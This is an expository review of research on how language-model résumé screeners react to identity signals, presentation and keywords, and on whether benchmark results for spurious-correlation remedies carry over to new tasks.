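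The cues fall into three kinds:

- Identity signals are names, pronouns and memberships that suggest a person's gender or ethnicity. They are irrelevant to almost every job.
- Presentation covers length, layout and polish. It is mostly irrelevant too, except for jobs that involve writing.
- Keywords without substance are terms from the job description with no experience behind them. The same words are good evidence when they describe real work, so deleting them is no remedy.

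### Occupation as a stand-in for hiring

*Bias in Bios* (De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues, 2019) avoided this problem by studying occupation prediction, a task whose correct answers are known. The researchers collected several hundred thousand online biographies and trained classifiers to predict which of 28 occupations each person held. In many male-dominated occupations, the classifiers identified women's occupation correctly less often than men's, and the reverse was true in many female-dominated ones. Removing names and pronouns narrowed these gaps but did not close them.

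Such a gap can make an existing imbalance worse. Suppose 200 of 1,000 surgeons are women, and a classifier recognises 80% of the men and 60% of the women. It finds 640 men and 120 women, so women make up 20% of the surgeons but only 16% of those it finds. A recruiter who used it to search for surgeons would see too few women.

But the label records a job that someone already has, and the data include no applications or rejections. The study gives a good reason to look for gender cues in hiring tools, but the gaps it reports don't estimate how often such a tool rejects a better candidate. The same limit applies to the experiments that planted tokens in biographies.

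### Choosing the better candidate

In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) built pairs of résumés with a known right answer. If one candidate has all of another's relevant qualifications and at least one more, the screener should prefer that candidate. If both have the same relevant qualifications, it should decline to choose. This avoids using past hiring decisions, which may be biased, as the standard.

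The researchers took 186 job descriptions and had language models write résumés that met exactly the required qualifications. They removed one to three required qualifications or added one to three preferred ones. When a pair of résumés differed by one qualification, the nine models chose the better candidate in 44–93% of cases. When the pair differed by three, they did so in 73–99%.

Declining to choose counts as a failure here, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean a model prefers weaker candidates. The table separates these two errors for software-engineering jobs. The last column covers pairs with equal qualifications, where declining is correct.

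| Model | Chose the better candidate | Declined to choose | Chose the worse candidate | Declined between equals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74% | 12% | 14% | 18% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 72% | 26% | 2% | 96% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 96% | 4% | 0% | 37% |
| GPT-5 | 94% | 4% | 2% | 98% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97% | 3% | 0% | 95% |

The smaller Llama model chose the worse candidate seven times as often as the larger one, although the two look equally good in the first column. If a recruiter handles the pairs a model declines, the larger model's failures take up the employer's time, while the smaller model's failures keep better candidates from getting an interview. Gemma nearly always found the better candidate when there was one, but it usually picked someone even when neither was better.

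The two résumés carried different identity signals, but the researchers had also reworded them, so either difference could have decided those choices between equally qualified candidates. Only a consistent preference for one group suggests that identity was the cause.

On real résumés from a Reddit forum, the models chose the better candidate nine percentage points less often on average than on the synthetic test, and Llama 3.3 70B fell from 72% to 43%. The models ranked about the same on both, so the synthetic test was a better guide to which model to choose than to how accurate it would be on real résumés.

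### Same competence, different presentation

Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, tested presentation by fixing each candidate's competence before writing any text. For each of 17 occupations, they created two qualified, two borderline and two underqualified candidates, with set skills, achievements and years of experience. They then produced an original résumé in bullet points and four variants of it:

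- The verbose variant added redundant summary language.
- The restructured variant turned the bullet points into paragraphs.
- The AI-polished variant improved the tone and fluency.
- The layout variant imitated the damage that occurs when software extracts text from a document.

A rule-based check rejected any variant that lost a required fact, added an unsupported skill or revealed the candidate's level. It passed 505 of 510 résumés. For pairs at the same level, the original résumés also had to match exactly in required skills, tasks and years of experience.

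Six small open models scored each résumé separately. If candidates i and j receive scores s_i and s_j, the decision is

D(i, j) = sign(s_i − s_j)

and the flip rate is the share of decisions that change when both résumés switch from the original to the same variant. Validity is the share of pairs with a stronger candidate in which that candidate scores higher.

| Model | Validity | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|
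| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.1% | 29.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 64.4% | 41.4% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 61.1% | 31.1% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 57.6% | 45.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 55.5% | 37.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 55.1% | 28.5% |
| BM25 (word matching, no language model) | 48.8% | 4.0% |

The most and least valid of the six models had almost the same flip rate, so a test of either validity or stability provides little information about the other. When Chen and Xiao put the prompt into the chat format Gemma was tuned on, Gemma's validity doubled from 28.7% to 57.6%, but it became less stable, with its flip rate rising from 36.3% to 45.6%.

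BM25's low flip rate supports the claim that the edits kept the key terms. The edits may still have lost information a careful reader would use, since a damaged layout can make it unclear which employer goes with which achievement. For Qwen, the layout variant caused the most flips (47.2%) and the verbose variant the fewest (25.2%).

The flip rates also include some harmless changes, because three of the 15 pairs in each occupation consist of candidates at the same level, and reversing their order harms neither candidate. Even if all of those comparisons flipped, Llama 3.1 would still have changed about 12% of its decisions between candidates of different levels. Some of these changes may have corrected an earlier mistake.

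A more serious gap is that Chen and Xiao don't report how often a decision changes when a model scores the same résumés twice. *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* (Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues, 2026), an audit of a compact recruitment model, compares its effects with a noise floor from name substitutions and typing variations. Without a similar baseline, the 28.5–45.6% range can't be attributed entirely to presentation. However, Chen and Xiao always applied the same edit to both résumés in a pair, and the effect could be larger among real applicants, whose résumés differ in presentation.

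### Which model wrote the cover letter

Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026) tested that kind of competition with newer models in *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*. Eleven models wrote cover letters for the same 500 candidates, and nine of them also scored the applications from 1 to 10. Each evaluator scored every application four times, and its scores varied little between runs.

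With only the letter to go on, evaluators scored Gemini 3.5 Flash's letters 0.45 points above their average for the same candidate and Llama 3.1 8B's 0.53 points below. Once they also saw the CV, the largest average advantage fell to 0.12 points. That could still matter when candidates are close. In the worst pairing of writers, where the stronger candidates used a disfavoured model, about 1.8 of 25 strong candidates lost their place to a weaker one because of the letter's author. ("Strong" here means that the CV's text was similar to the job description, which is a rough measure of merit.)

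Adding CVs to the cover letters changed which evaluators were most and least biased. The measure of bias was how consistently each of the nine evaluators ranked some writers above others. Gemini 3.5 Flash was the most biased with letters alone and the least biased with letters and CVs. DeepSeek V3.2 became the most biased when CVs were added. An employer who tested models only on cover letters could therefore have chosen a poor one for screening full applications.

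Pagan and colleagues trace the preferences to features such as readability and how closely the letter matches the job advertisement. A close match used to be some evidence of an applicant's effort or skill. When a model writes the letter, the match mostly reflects which model the applicant used, so the cue is now more spurious, even if the text is the same. Applicants who ran a free model on their own computer did worst, although the study included only two such models, both small.

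### Keywords without substance

Webster (2025), in *Fairness Is Not Enough*, tested keyword stuffing with two constructed résumés for a finance director's job. Both described a career in the service industry. One was well written and listed no finance experience, while the other was full of finance terms in irrelevant contexts, such as overhearing conversations about working capital. Webster submitted each résumé three times to 13 versions of eight public chatbots and asked for a rating out of 100.

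The fast version of Grok gave the plain résumé an average of 15 and the stuffed one 92. The slow version of Mistral's LeChat gave them 10 and 89.5. The fast versions of ChatGPT and Gemini gave both résumés uniformly low scores, and ChatGPT's output likened the stuffed résumé to satire.

Differences of almost 80 points are too large to be chance, so the reliance finding is convincing for those two chatbots. But the test used only one pair of résumés, one job and six ratings per chatbot, so it can't show how much a few extra keywords would help an ordinary applicant. The résumés also differed in more than their keywords, and developers have since replaced the models. The opposite error is probably more common. In a survey of executives cited in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, 88% agreed that their systems screen out qualified people whose résumés don't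 match the job description exactly.

Webster's other tests show why a bias audit alone can mislead, since a screener that gives nearly everyone the same score will pass whether or not it can judge an application. When rating applicants for a human-resources job, Grok gave 92 to the suitable résumé, 92 to one from a fraud-team manager and 89 to one from a finance manager. It also gave every demographic group identical scores on two of the three résumés in the bias test.

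### Three outputs from the same résumé

In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) followed the same candidates through several decisions. They took 2,484 anonymous résumés and made twelve versions of each, one for every combination of two genders and six ethnic groups. The versions had the same work history, education and skills, but differed in the name and title, the pronouns, a clause about memberships and languages, and some descriptive wording. A male version might say "decisive" where the female one said "empathetic".

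Five models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek, Llama and Mistral) estimated a salary, listed ten suitable jobs in order and wrote a short recommendation. Each model did this both as an ordinary recruiter and as a senior expert with fairness training.

In a follow-up with 300 of the résumés and four of the models, the researchers separated the effect of the line with the name, title and pronouns from the effect of the descriptive wording. The last column shows the effect of that line when the wording was the same.

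| Output | Difference between male and female versions | Effect of the name line alone |
|---|---|---|
| Salary estimate | Male version 1.0–2.8% higher, in all ten combinations | Higher for men in four of eight combinations |
| First job title | Managerial 0.5–2.0 points more often for men; clear in eight of ten combinations | Not tested |
| Recommendation | 0.8–2.3 points more of the adjectives about women express warmth | No clear effect on warmth |

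The apparent gender bias depends on which output an auditor measures. Salaries consistently favored men, job titles tilted slightly towards managerial roles for men, and recommendations were very slightly more positive about women. Higher pay, managerial jobs and cooler descriptions all fit the same stereotype of men. The salary gap came partly from the name line and partly from the résumé's wording, whereas the recommendations mostly repeated adjectives that the researchers had put into the résumé. Removing names would therefore reduce some of the salary gaps but barely change the recommendations.

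Some of the wording may also not be spurious. Male versions could include phrases such as "technical lead" where female versions had "people manager", and a recruiter might reasonably read these as describing different experience.

The job lists show how easily random variation between answers can be mistaken for gender bias. The male and female versions shared few titles. For GPT-4o-mini, the titles in both top-five lists made up on average 37% of all the titles in either. But in a small check of the same model on eight different résumés, two answers to exactly the same prompt overlapped by 52%, about as much as answers for men and women did (53%). The gender experiment on hospital summaries had no such control.

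Studies that have models choose whom to interview, rather than produce the outputs above, often find bias in the opposite direction. When Castleman and colleagues forced models to choose between equally qualified candidates, the models tended to select White men least often, although GPT-5 showed almost no difference. In an experiment by Karvonen and Marks that Keita and colleagues cite, interview decisions favoured Black and female candidates by up to 12 percentage points. So a model might shortlist women more often and still suggest lower pay for them. None of these studies tested both interview decisions and pay suggestions on the same candidates, so differences in models, prompts or identity signals could also explain the conflict.

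Instructions did not reliably reduce bias. Telling the models to base the salary only on the name, while still showing them the full résumé, widened the gap in eight of the ten combinations. The role with fairness training narrowed it in seven of 15 comparisons and widened it in two, always by small amounts. Simple instructions to avoid bias also failed in Karvonen and Marks's experiment once the prompt included realistic detail about the job.

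Hiding the name can itself change a résumé's score. In Webster's audit, the fast version of Gemini rated an underqualified résumé 8 to 24 points lower with any name on it than with the words "Name Redacted". Comparing only the named groups with one another would have missed most of this effect.

### Whether human review catches the errors

Many employers rely on people to correct a model's mistakes. The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) cites a survey in which 80% of organisations using AI hiring tools said they don't reject applicants without human review. This review helps only if reviewers notice the model's errors and overrule it.

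Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, tested this with 528 people recruited online. Participants had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three candidates to interview. Four candidates were qualified: two White men and two men from one other group. The fifth was unqualified. The researchers simulated the AI recommendations, so they could control how biased the recommendations were.

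For well-paid jobs, participants gave White candidates two of the three places in 49% of trials without recommendations. The share rose to 75% when recommendations moderately favoured White candidates, at rates modelled on real systems. It reached 90% when the system recommended only the two White candidates, and fell to 9% when it recommended only the other two. Even participants who thought the recommendations were poor shifted their choices towards them.

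The experiment's design made the recommendations easy to accept. The four qualified candidates were about equally good, so following the system didn't mean choosing worse people. A participant who accepted both of its suggestions and added one more person automatically gave the favoured group a majority. The system never recommended the unqualified candidate, and the researchers discarded every trial in which a participant chose him. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether people would overrule a clearly bad recommendation.

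Human review is likely to catch some empty keywords but much less likely to catch a preference for certain names or writing styles. A reviewer who reads a keyword-stuffed résumé can see that there is no experience behind the terms. When a system is biased between equally good candidates, everyone it recommends is qualified, so the bias is visible only as a pattern across many decisions. A recruiter handling one vacancy may never see enough of them.

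Professional recruiters might do better than online volunteers, but there is reason to doubt it. Prior hiring experience made no clear difference in Wilson and colleagues' exploratory analysis. *Identifying and Improving Disability Bias in GPT-Based Resume Screening* (Glazko, Mohammed and colleagues, 2024) cites research in which even experienced recruiters who distrusted AI could still accept its inconsistent advice. In another experiment, cited by Webster, about 60% of participants did not recognise that a hiring algorithm was biased, even when asked to look for bias.

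Wilson and colleagues note that earlier experiments disagree about whether people amplify or reduce an AI system's bias. Few studies compare the fairness of human, AI and combined decisions, according to a 2026 study by Kaya and Bogers, as summarized by NERDS, a research group in Copenhagen. *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions*, a Brookings article by the researchers who ran the résumé experiment, argues that rules requiring a human in the loop fall short. Their results support this for close calls between qualified people.

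Having participants take a quick test of their unconscious associations between race and status before screening was at best a weak remedy. Those who took it chose candidates who defied the stereotype about 13 percentage points more often, but no individual comparison was statistically significant.

Human reviewers also can't correct errors they never see. If a model ranks 1,000 applicants and a recruiter opens only the top 50, a good candidate who falls to 60th because of a damaged résumé layout gets no human review.

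## Whether benchmark results predict which remedy works on another task

If a recruiter never sees the good candidates that a model ranks too low, the employer has to start with a model or training method that makes fewer such errors. Few employers or hospitals can try every remedy on their own data, so they may choose the one that did best on a published benchmark. Earlier cases give reason to doubt that it will also do best on their task. In the UNMASK experiments, deep feature reweighting (DFR) did best on comment moderation and worst on inference, and reasoning prompts had conflicting results on two sets of clinical notes. Larger comparisons of remedies exist, but they mainly cover images and older models.

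### Benchmarks that disagree

*Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) compared the worst-group accuracy of 22 training methods, including standard training, on eight benchmarks. Six benchmarks contain images, and two (MultiNLI and CivilComments) contain text. The image models were ResNet-50, a standard network from 2015, and the text models were BERT.

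The image benchmark Waterbirds shows land birds and water birds against land or water backgrounds that usually match the bird. NICO++, another image benchmark, shows common objects, plants and animals in settings such as grass, water or dim light. In the published results that Bell and colleagues analysed, DFR was the best method on Waterbirds and the second worst on NICO++. Across all the methods, scores on the two benchmarks were negatively correlated. Scores varied about as much on Waterbirds (a standard deviation of 6.2 points) as on NICO++ (5.8), so the negative correlation did not arise because every method did equally well on one of them.

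The top-ranked method can change even on a single benchmark. LISA, which blends pairs of training examples, performs best on Waterbirds in a later comparison in the same paper that follows the same evaluation procedure. The paper doesn't explain the difference, but a ranking that depends on small margins and a few training runs will partly reflect chance.

### Three requirements for a benchmark

Bell and colleagues propose that a benchmark has to meet three requirements before anyone uses it to choose a remedy:

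- Standard training must fail on it, in the sense that accuracy differs between groups. Otherwise there is nothing to repair.
- It must discriminate between methods, giving them different worst-group accuracies.
- It must have convergent validity, which means that its results agree with those of similar benchmarks and disagree with those of dissimilar ones.

They measure the first two as standard deviations, across groups and across methods. The third requires a way to decide which benchmarks are similar, so they introduce a quantity called K.

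### Measuring the difficulty a cue adds

To compute K, a researcher trains the same model twice. The first version uses standard training. The second gives each training example a weight of N/N_g, where N is the number of training examples and N_g is the number in that example's group. If 1,000 texts fall into two groups of 450 and two of 50, each text in a large group gets a weight of 2.2 and each text in a small group gets 20. Following the cue then costs the model as much on the exceptions as it gains on the typical cases. K compares how well the two versions explain the worst group in the test set:

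K = log [ P(Y | X, reweighted model) / P(Y | X, standard model) ]

where X stands for the inputs in that group and Y for their correct labels. If the standard model gives the correct label of a text a probability of 0.3 and the reweighted model gives it 0.6, the ratio is 2 and its natural logarithm is 0.69. A high K means that the cue makes the task much harder for a model with standard training. A K near zero means that it hardly matters, and a negative K means that reweighting made the fit worse.

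K is meant to reflect how strongly the cue and the label are associated, how easily the model can learn the cue, and how hard the task itself is. A purely statistical measure of association captures only the first. Bell and colleagues checked the other two by altering Waterbirds. K fell when they added noise to the backgrounds, which made the cue harder to use, and rose when they added noise to the birds, which made the real evidence harder to use. The same competition between cue and evidence seemed to explain why a planted date had a larger effect on commonsense questions than on film reviews.

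The table gives K and the scores on the three requirements for five benchmarks. The convergent validity score is how much a benchmark's correlation with other benchmarks falls for each unit of difference in K.

| Benchmark | K | Spread across groups | Spread across methods | Convergent validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI (sentence pairs) | −0.15 | 10.8 | 10.9 | −0.04 |
| CivilComments (comments) | 1.00 | 19.4 | 8.1 | 0.30 |
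| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | 1.35 | 31.5 | 22.9 | 0.33 |
| Waterbirds (bird pictures) | 1.32 | 12.7 | 5.3 | 0.41 |
| ImageNetBG (objects and backgrounds) | −0.01 | 0.7 | 2.2 | 0.03 |

ImageNetBG meets none of the three requirements. MultiNLI meets the first two but not the third, so Bell and colleagues advise against using it to compare remedies. They note that this is not a criticism of the dataset, which its creators built for another purpose.

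However, MultiNLI's failure is weakly supported. It was one of only two text benchmarks, so its convergent validity score comes almost entirely from comparisons with image benchmarks. Bell and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that K depends on the model, and that a value from BERT can't be compared with one from ResNet. By that reasoning, CivilComments' pass is also weakly supported.

The negative K for MultiNLI, which concerns negation words, is also hard to reconcile with the UNMASK experiments, where product of experts raised BERT's accuracy on the worst negation group from 62% to 71%. Product of experts is a different remedy from reweighting, and that alone may explain the discrepancy. Another possible explanation is that K is based on probabilities, so a few very confident errors can outweigh a larger number of corrected answers.

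### Copying the winner from the nearest benchmark

Bell and colleagues suggest a simple recipe. A developer computes K for the new dataset, finds the valid benchmark with the closest K, and uses the method that did best there. They tested this on eight image datasets by treating each as if it were new. The alternatives were to use the method with the best average over all benchmarks, which was GroupDRO, or over the valid ones, which was ReSample. GroupDRO concentrates training on whichever group currently has the highest error, and ReSample draws examples from small groups more often. The table gives the worst-group accuracy for each choice:

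| New dataset | Nearest benchmark | Its winner | GroupDRO | ReSample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA (hair colour) | CheXpert | 87.41 | 87.22 | 85.37 |
| CheXpert | Citybirds | 73.95 | 71.82 | 74.21 |
| Citybirds | Waterbirds | 88.52 | 89.46 | 88.16 |
| Coloured digits | Waterbirds | 71.09 | 70.83 | 70.99 |
| MetaShift (cats and dogs) | Coloured digits | 72.31 | 75.90 | 80.00 |
| NICO++ | MetaShift | 35.56 | 33.33 | 35.56 |
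| Waterbirds | Citybirds | 86.68 | 84.79 | 85.57 |
| Dollar Street (household objects) | NICO++ | 59.25 | 58.65 | 58.81 |
| Average | | 71.85 | 71.50 | 72.33 |

The recipe beat both alternatives on four of the eight datasets and tied for best on a fifth. But its winning margins over the better alternative were only 0.10 to 1.11 points, and it lost by 7.69 on MetaShift, which left its average slightly below ReSample's. The MetaShift loss may reflect the shortage of benchmarks more than a weakness in the recipe, because the nearest valid benchmark was not very near (a K of 0.80 against 0.18). Without MetaShift, the recipe has the best average by about half a point.

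Citybirds is stronger evidence against the recipe. Bell and colleagues made it with the same software as Waterbirds and the same number of images per group, but replaced the land and water backgrounds with rural and urban ones. Both have a K of 1.32. Benchmarks this similar should be the most likely to share a best method, yet LISA did best on Waterbirds and plain reweighting did best on Citybirds, where LISA scored two points lower.

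The test also includes one transfer from a harmless task to a medical one. The benchmark nearest to the CheXpert X-rays was Citybirds, which consists of edited bird pictures. The best method on Citybirds scored 73.95% on CheXpert, about one point below the best of all 22 methods and two points above GroupDRO, so a developer who chose it for X-rays would have done reasonably well. However, ReSample did equally well without any matching by K.

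Nobody could test the recipe on text because ruling out MultiNLI left no other text benchmark to match with CivilComments. In the paper's results, GroupDRO was the best method on both text benchmarks, with 75.58% on MultiNLI and 72.53% on CivilComments, so using the best method from one on the other would have worked. This is encouraging but weak evidence, since it comes from a single pair of datasets and ReSample was only 0.03 points behind on CivilComments.

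A more cautious lesson is to avoid methods that do well only under specific conditions. GroupDRO, ReSample, reweighting and CRT (which retrains the final classifier on balanced data) all had high median accuracy and varied little across benchmarks. All of them need training examples labeled for the spurious cue, so someone has to identify that cue first.

### Learning which remedy suits which data

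Jiang and Teney (2024), in *OOD-Chameleon*, tested a different way to choose a remedy, including on text. They made 720 small datasets by resampling CivilComments, varying dataset size, cue strength, and the balance of labels and cues. On each they trained five methods: standard training, GroupDRO, oversampling small groups, undersampling large ones, and logit adjustment, which requires a wider margin of confidence on small groups. They then trained a small neural network to predict, from a dataset's measured properties, which methods would come within five points of the best.

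After learning from CivilComments, this selector chose methods for 180 datasets made from MultiNLI. The table gives the average worst-group error there, so lower is better:

| Way of choosing | BERT | BERT fine-tuned on CivilComments |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 67.1% | 63.6% |
| The single best method on the source datasets | 63.6% | 61.4% |
| Selector with basic properties only | 59.2% | 57.4% |
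| Selector with all measured properties | 58.3% | 56.6% |
| Perfect choice every time | 55.9% | 54.2% |

Using the remedy that did best overall worked better than choosing one at random, and choosing by the properties of the data worked better still. The full selector achieved about two-thirds of the possible improvement over the single best remedy. This is the best evidence that knowledge about remedies can carry over from one language task to another, at least as a rule for which remedy suits which data.

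A selector given only trivial dataset properties achieved 4.4 of the 5.3 points that the full selector gained with ordinary BERT, so most of the gain did not require measuring the cue. On an image task, Jiang and Teney also tried a nearest-neighbour rule, which resembles the recipe based on K. It chose a suitable method 39% of the time, compared with 75% for the neural network.

A simplified version of the selector gives some usable rules. Undersampling works best when the cue is strong and data are plentiful, and GroupDRO also needs enough examples. Logit adjustment suits strong cues in small datasets. Standard training or oversampling works best when the shift is mild. A hospital with few notes might therefore need a different remedy from a large moderation service, even if both face the same kind of cue.

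The absolute results are poor, however. Even with a perfect choice of method, the error rate for the worst group was above 50%, which is worse than random guessing on these two-label tasks. Jiang and Teney trained only a final layer on a fixed BERT, which limits what any of the methods could do. They also built every dataset by resampling, and describe a test on naturally occurring shifts as the crucial next step.

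### Accuracy on the line

Some results suggest that the choice of remedy hardly matters. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) retested methods meant to improve models' performance on new kinds of data. On seven image datasets, carefully tuned standard training performed as well as the best of these methods.

A related pattern, known as accuracy on the line, appears when researchers test many models both on data like their training data and on shifted data. Models that do better on the first usually do better on the second. The formal definition requires that, for every model,

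| Φ⁻¹(accuracy on familiar data) − a · Φ⁻¹(accuracy on shifted data) | ≤ ε

where ε is small and a is the same for all models. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage to a position on the bell curve. It stretches the ends of the scale, so a rise from 98% to 99% counts about eleven times as much as one from 50% to 51%. If a is positive, better models on familiar data are also better on shifted data.

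Many researchers took this to mean that harmful cues are rare in practice. If models gained accuracy by using cues that fail elsewhere, the most accurate models should lose the most when the data change. On this view, a developer could largely ignore remedies and pick the model with the highest ordinary test score.

### Tests that leave the cue intact

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, reply that most of these benchmarks can't reveal the problem. They derive conditions that a shift must meet to expose a model's reliance on a cue, and prove that accuracy on the line disappears under such a shift. Most of the leading benchmarks they audited still show accuracy on the line, which suggests that the cues in them remain useful after the shift.

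*On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* (2024), an earlier workshop paper, states one such condition in words. In the shifted data, the correlation between cue and label must be either reversed or sufficiently weaker. In the example that introduced distribution shifts, a cue-only model scored 90% on the original data and an evidence-only model scored 85%. If the cue agrees with the label in 88% of the new texts, the cue-only model is still ahead, and the test seems to show that relying on the cue is harmless. The ranking changes only when agreement falls below 85%. A real shift can therefore lower every model's score and still fail to expose reliance on the cue.

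Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) illustrates the danger with X-rays of collapsed lungs. Many show a chest tube, which doctors insert after diagnosing the condition, so the tube is a cue that leaks the diagnosis. A model that relies on the tube would pass a test at a second hospital that also X-rays patients after treatment, because the correlation would hold there too. It would fail on patients without a tube, who most need a diagnosis. According to the same account, the researchers also applied their conditions to CivilComments and concluded that cues are a concern for language models too.

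Splitting the fake-news corpus ISOT by topic had the same weakness, because Reuters' style remained a cue. In question answering, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) compared shifted test sets with known shortcuts and found that the sets differ vastly in how well they reveal a model's reliance on those shortcuts.

### Averages that hide failing subsets

Average accuracy can hide a model's reliance on a cue even when the test set includes examples where the cue misleads. Suppose a cue misleads models on 100 of 1,000 comments. A weak model gets 80% of the ordinary comments and 60% of the misleading ones right, for a total of 780. A stronger model gets 92% and 40% right, for a total of 868, so it scores higher overall despite doing much worse on the misleading comments.

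Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched for such subsets automatically. Their method, OODSelect, starts with hundreds or thousands of trained models and a record of which test examples each got right. It then looks for a subset of a given size on which the models' accuracy has the lowest possible correlation with their ordinary accuracy.

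On CivilComments, with 710 models ranging from BERT to GPT-2, it found a subset of 25,000 of the 52,823 comments on which the correlation was about −0.3. On chest X-rays from a hospital system not used in training, the correlation was 0.86 over all 71,433 images but −0.60 on a subset of 55,000. Results varied greatly between datasets, and in one collection of drawings and photographs, only 6% of the test images formed such a subset.

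The researchers chose the subsets with one set of models and measured the correlations with another. This partly answers the objection that a search through enough examples will always find some that give the desired answer. The X-ray result was weaker but still held when the two sets contained different types of network. The correlation stayed positive on random subsets and was near zero on the examples that models most often got wrong, so general difficulty doesn't explain the pattern.

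Even a subset containing half the dataset may include few comments on which better models do worse. Adding comments that every model gets right raises all the models' scores on the subset but leaves their order unchanged. A thousand comments on which better models do worse, padded with 24,000 easy ones, would therefore give nearly the same correlation as the thousand alone. A correlation of −0.3 is also weak, since it accounts for only 9% of the variation between models.

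A negative correlation also doesn't prove that a cue is responsible. If annotators mislabeled some comments, better models would disagree with those labels more often and appear to do worse. The check on the hardest examples doesn't fully rule this out, because it covers only comments that nearly all models get wrong. For the X-rays, the researchers report that models with better overall accuracy did worse on patients with pleural conditions (disorders of the lining around the lungs) and an enlarged central chest area, but they offer no comparable description of the CivilComments subset.

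Newer models may also behave differently. The researchers tested models that handle both images and text, without training them on the task. The correlations on the selected image subsets were all positive, from 0.62 to 1.00. The researchers warn against reading this as robustness, because the models may have seen the public test data during training, or both the familiar and the shifted data may be new to them.

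Some researchers hold that a correlation that persists in aggregate isn't spurious, which follows if "spurious" means unreliable on new data but not if it means irrelevant to the task. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues use the association between gender and occupation to argue that real-world data can put the same bias in both the training and test sets, where it looks harmless. Choosing a résumé screener by ordinary accuracy could then favour one that works well for most applicants but misjudges those who don't fit the pattern.

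### Remedies on data from several hospitals

An early clinical comparison fits this account. In *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings*, Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2021) tested eight training methods, including standard training and GroupDRO, on intensive-care records from four regions and chest X-rays from four sites. They trained models on data from some of the regions or sites and tested them on one left out of training. On the X-rays, no method was consistently much better than standard training, as was also true on ordinary photographs.

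The researchers then planted cues in the intensive-care data. In one experiment they added a feature that copied the correct label but was reversed in some share of cases. In the strongest setting, the copy agreed with the label for 100%, 90% and 80% of patients at the three training sites, but for only 10% at the test site. The later theory requires this kind of drastic reversal for a test to reveal reliance on a cue. Across the planted shifts, special methods beat standard training only when the correlation was strong, and then only marginally.

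The result could mean that the cues that differ between real hospitals are too weak for these remedies to matter, or that these particular test sites shared the cues of the training sites. The unaltered data can't show which explanation is right. Either way, a remedy's success on a benchmark with an extreme cue is a poor reason to expect much from it on ordinary records. The study is even weaker evidence about clinical notes, because none of its data were text.

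Zhang and colleagues also sampled patients so that the frequency of the outcome differed between men and women. The special methods couldn't produce fairer models than standard training without losing overall performance.

### Too few exceptions to choose by

Choosing a remedy also requires data on whether it worked. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that a method is incomplete without a rule for choosing between trained versions of a model. According to Zhang and colleagues, they observed that most of the gains on an artificial benchmark of coloured digits disappear when researchers are not allowed to use test data to choose a version.

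Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, examined this problem under conditions meant to resemble medical practice. They used small image datasets with very strong cues and kept the same cues in the validation data. The validation data therefore contained few exceptions to the cue, which made it unreliable for choosing each method's settings.

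Simple arithmetic shows why. If the validation data contain ten exceptions and a model gets about 70% of such cases right, the standard error of its measured accuracy is

√(0.7 × 0.3 / 10) ≈ 14.5 percentage points

The differences between remedies in the test of K were mostly one or two points. Even with 1,000 exceptions, the standard error would be 1.4 points, and few hospitals will have that many for a rare condition.

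In this setting, methods that use explanations of a model's decisions generally did better than GroupDRO and DFR. Counterfactual knowledge distillation, which adds minimally altered images to the training data to break the link between cue and label, was the most consistent. It was also the only method tested that doesn't need examples marked for the cue. Bender helped develop it, so an independent replication would be valuable. The equivalent for text would be training on counterfactual edits, which are hard to write when the cue is hard to separate from the evidence.

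### Generative and discriminative classifiers

Instead of repairing a classifier, a developer might choose a type that relies less on cues to begin with. A discriminative classifier learns the probability of each label given the text. A generative classifier learns how probable the text would be under each label, and then picks

ŷ = argmax_y P(x | y) P(y)

where x is the text and P(y) is how common the label is. Earlier work, mostly on images, had suggested that generative classifiers avoid shortcuts, perhaps because they have to account for the whole input and not just its most predictive part.

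Kasa, Raavi and colleagues (2026), in *Generative vs Discriminative?*, found the reverse for text. They had a language model rewrite film reviews in either Generation Z slang or Shakespearean English, so that style predicted sentiment in the training data. When 90% of the reviews followed the pattern, BERT and a generative GPT-2 were both about 90% accurate overall, but on the worst group BERT's accuracy was about 27% and GPT-2's was near zero. The researchers reason that a generative classifier has to model the style as well as the opinion, so it assigns a low probability to a favourable review in Shakespearean English.

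BERT and GPT-2 also differ in many other ways, so the researchers compared small networks of almost equal size on artificial numerical data. The generative networks again did worse on the worst group. The two approaches would give the same answers with perfect models, because the formula above is another way to calculate the probability of a label given the text. The difference must therefore come from how imperfect models learn, and could change with the model and the amount of data.

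On CivilComments, they also tested two hybrids, which learn to predict words as generative models do but classify by predicting only the label. The table gives worst-group accuracy. The first two columns are for models trained from scratch.

| Classifier | Medium (30 million parameters) | Large (120 million) | Pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, discriminative | 43.3% | 42.2% | 44.8% |
| GPT-2, generative | 27.1% | 36.7% | 32.8% |
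| GPT-2, hybrid | 52.9% | 54.0% | 40.6% |
| Masked language model, hybrid | 48.3% | 44.2% | 50.0% |

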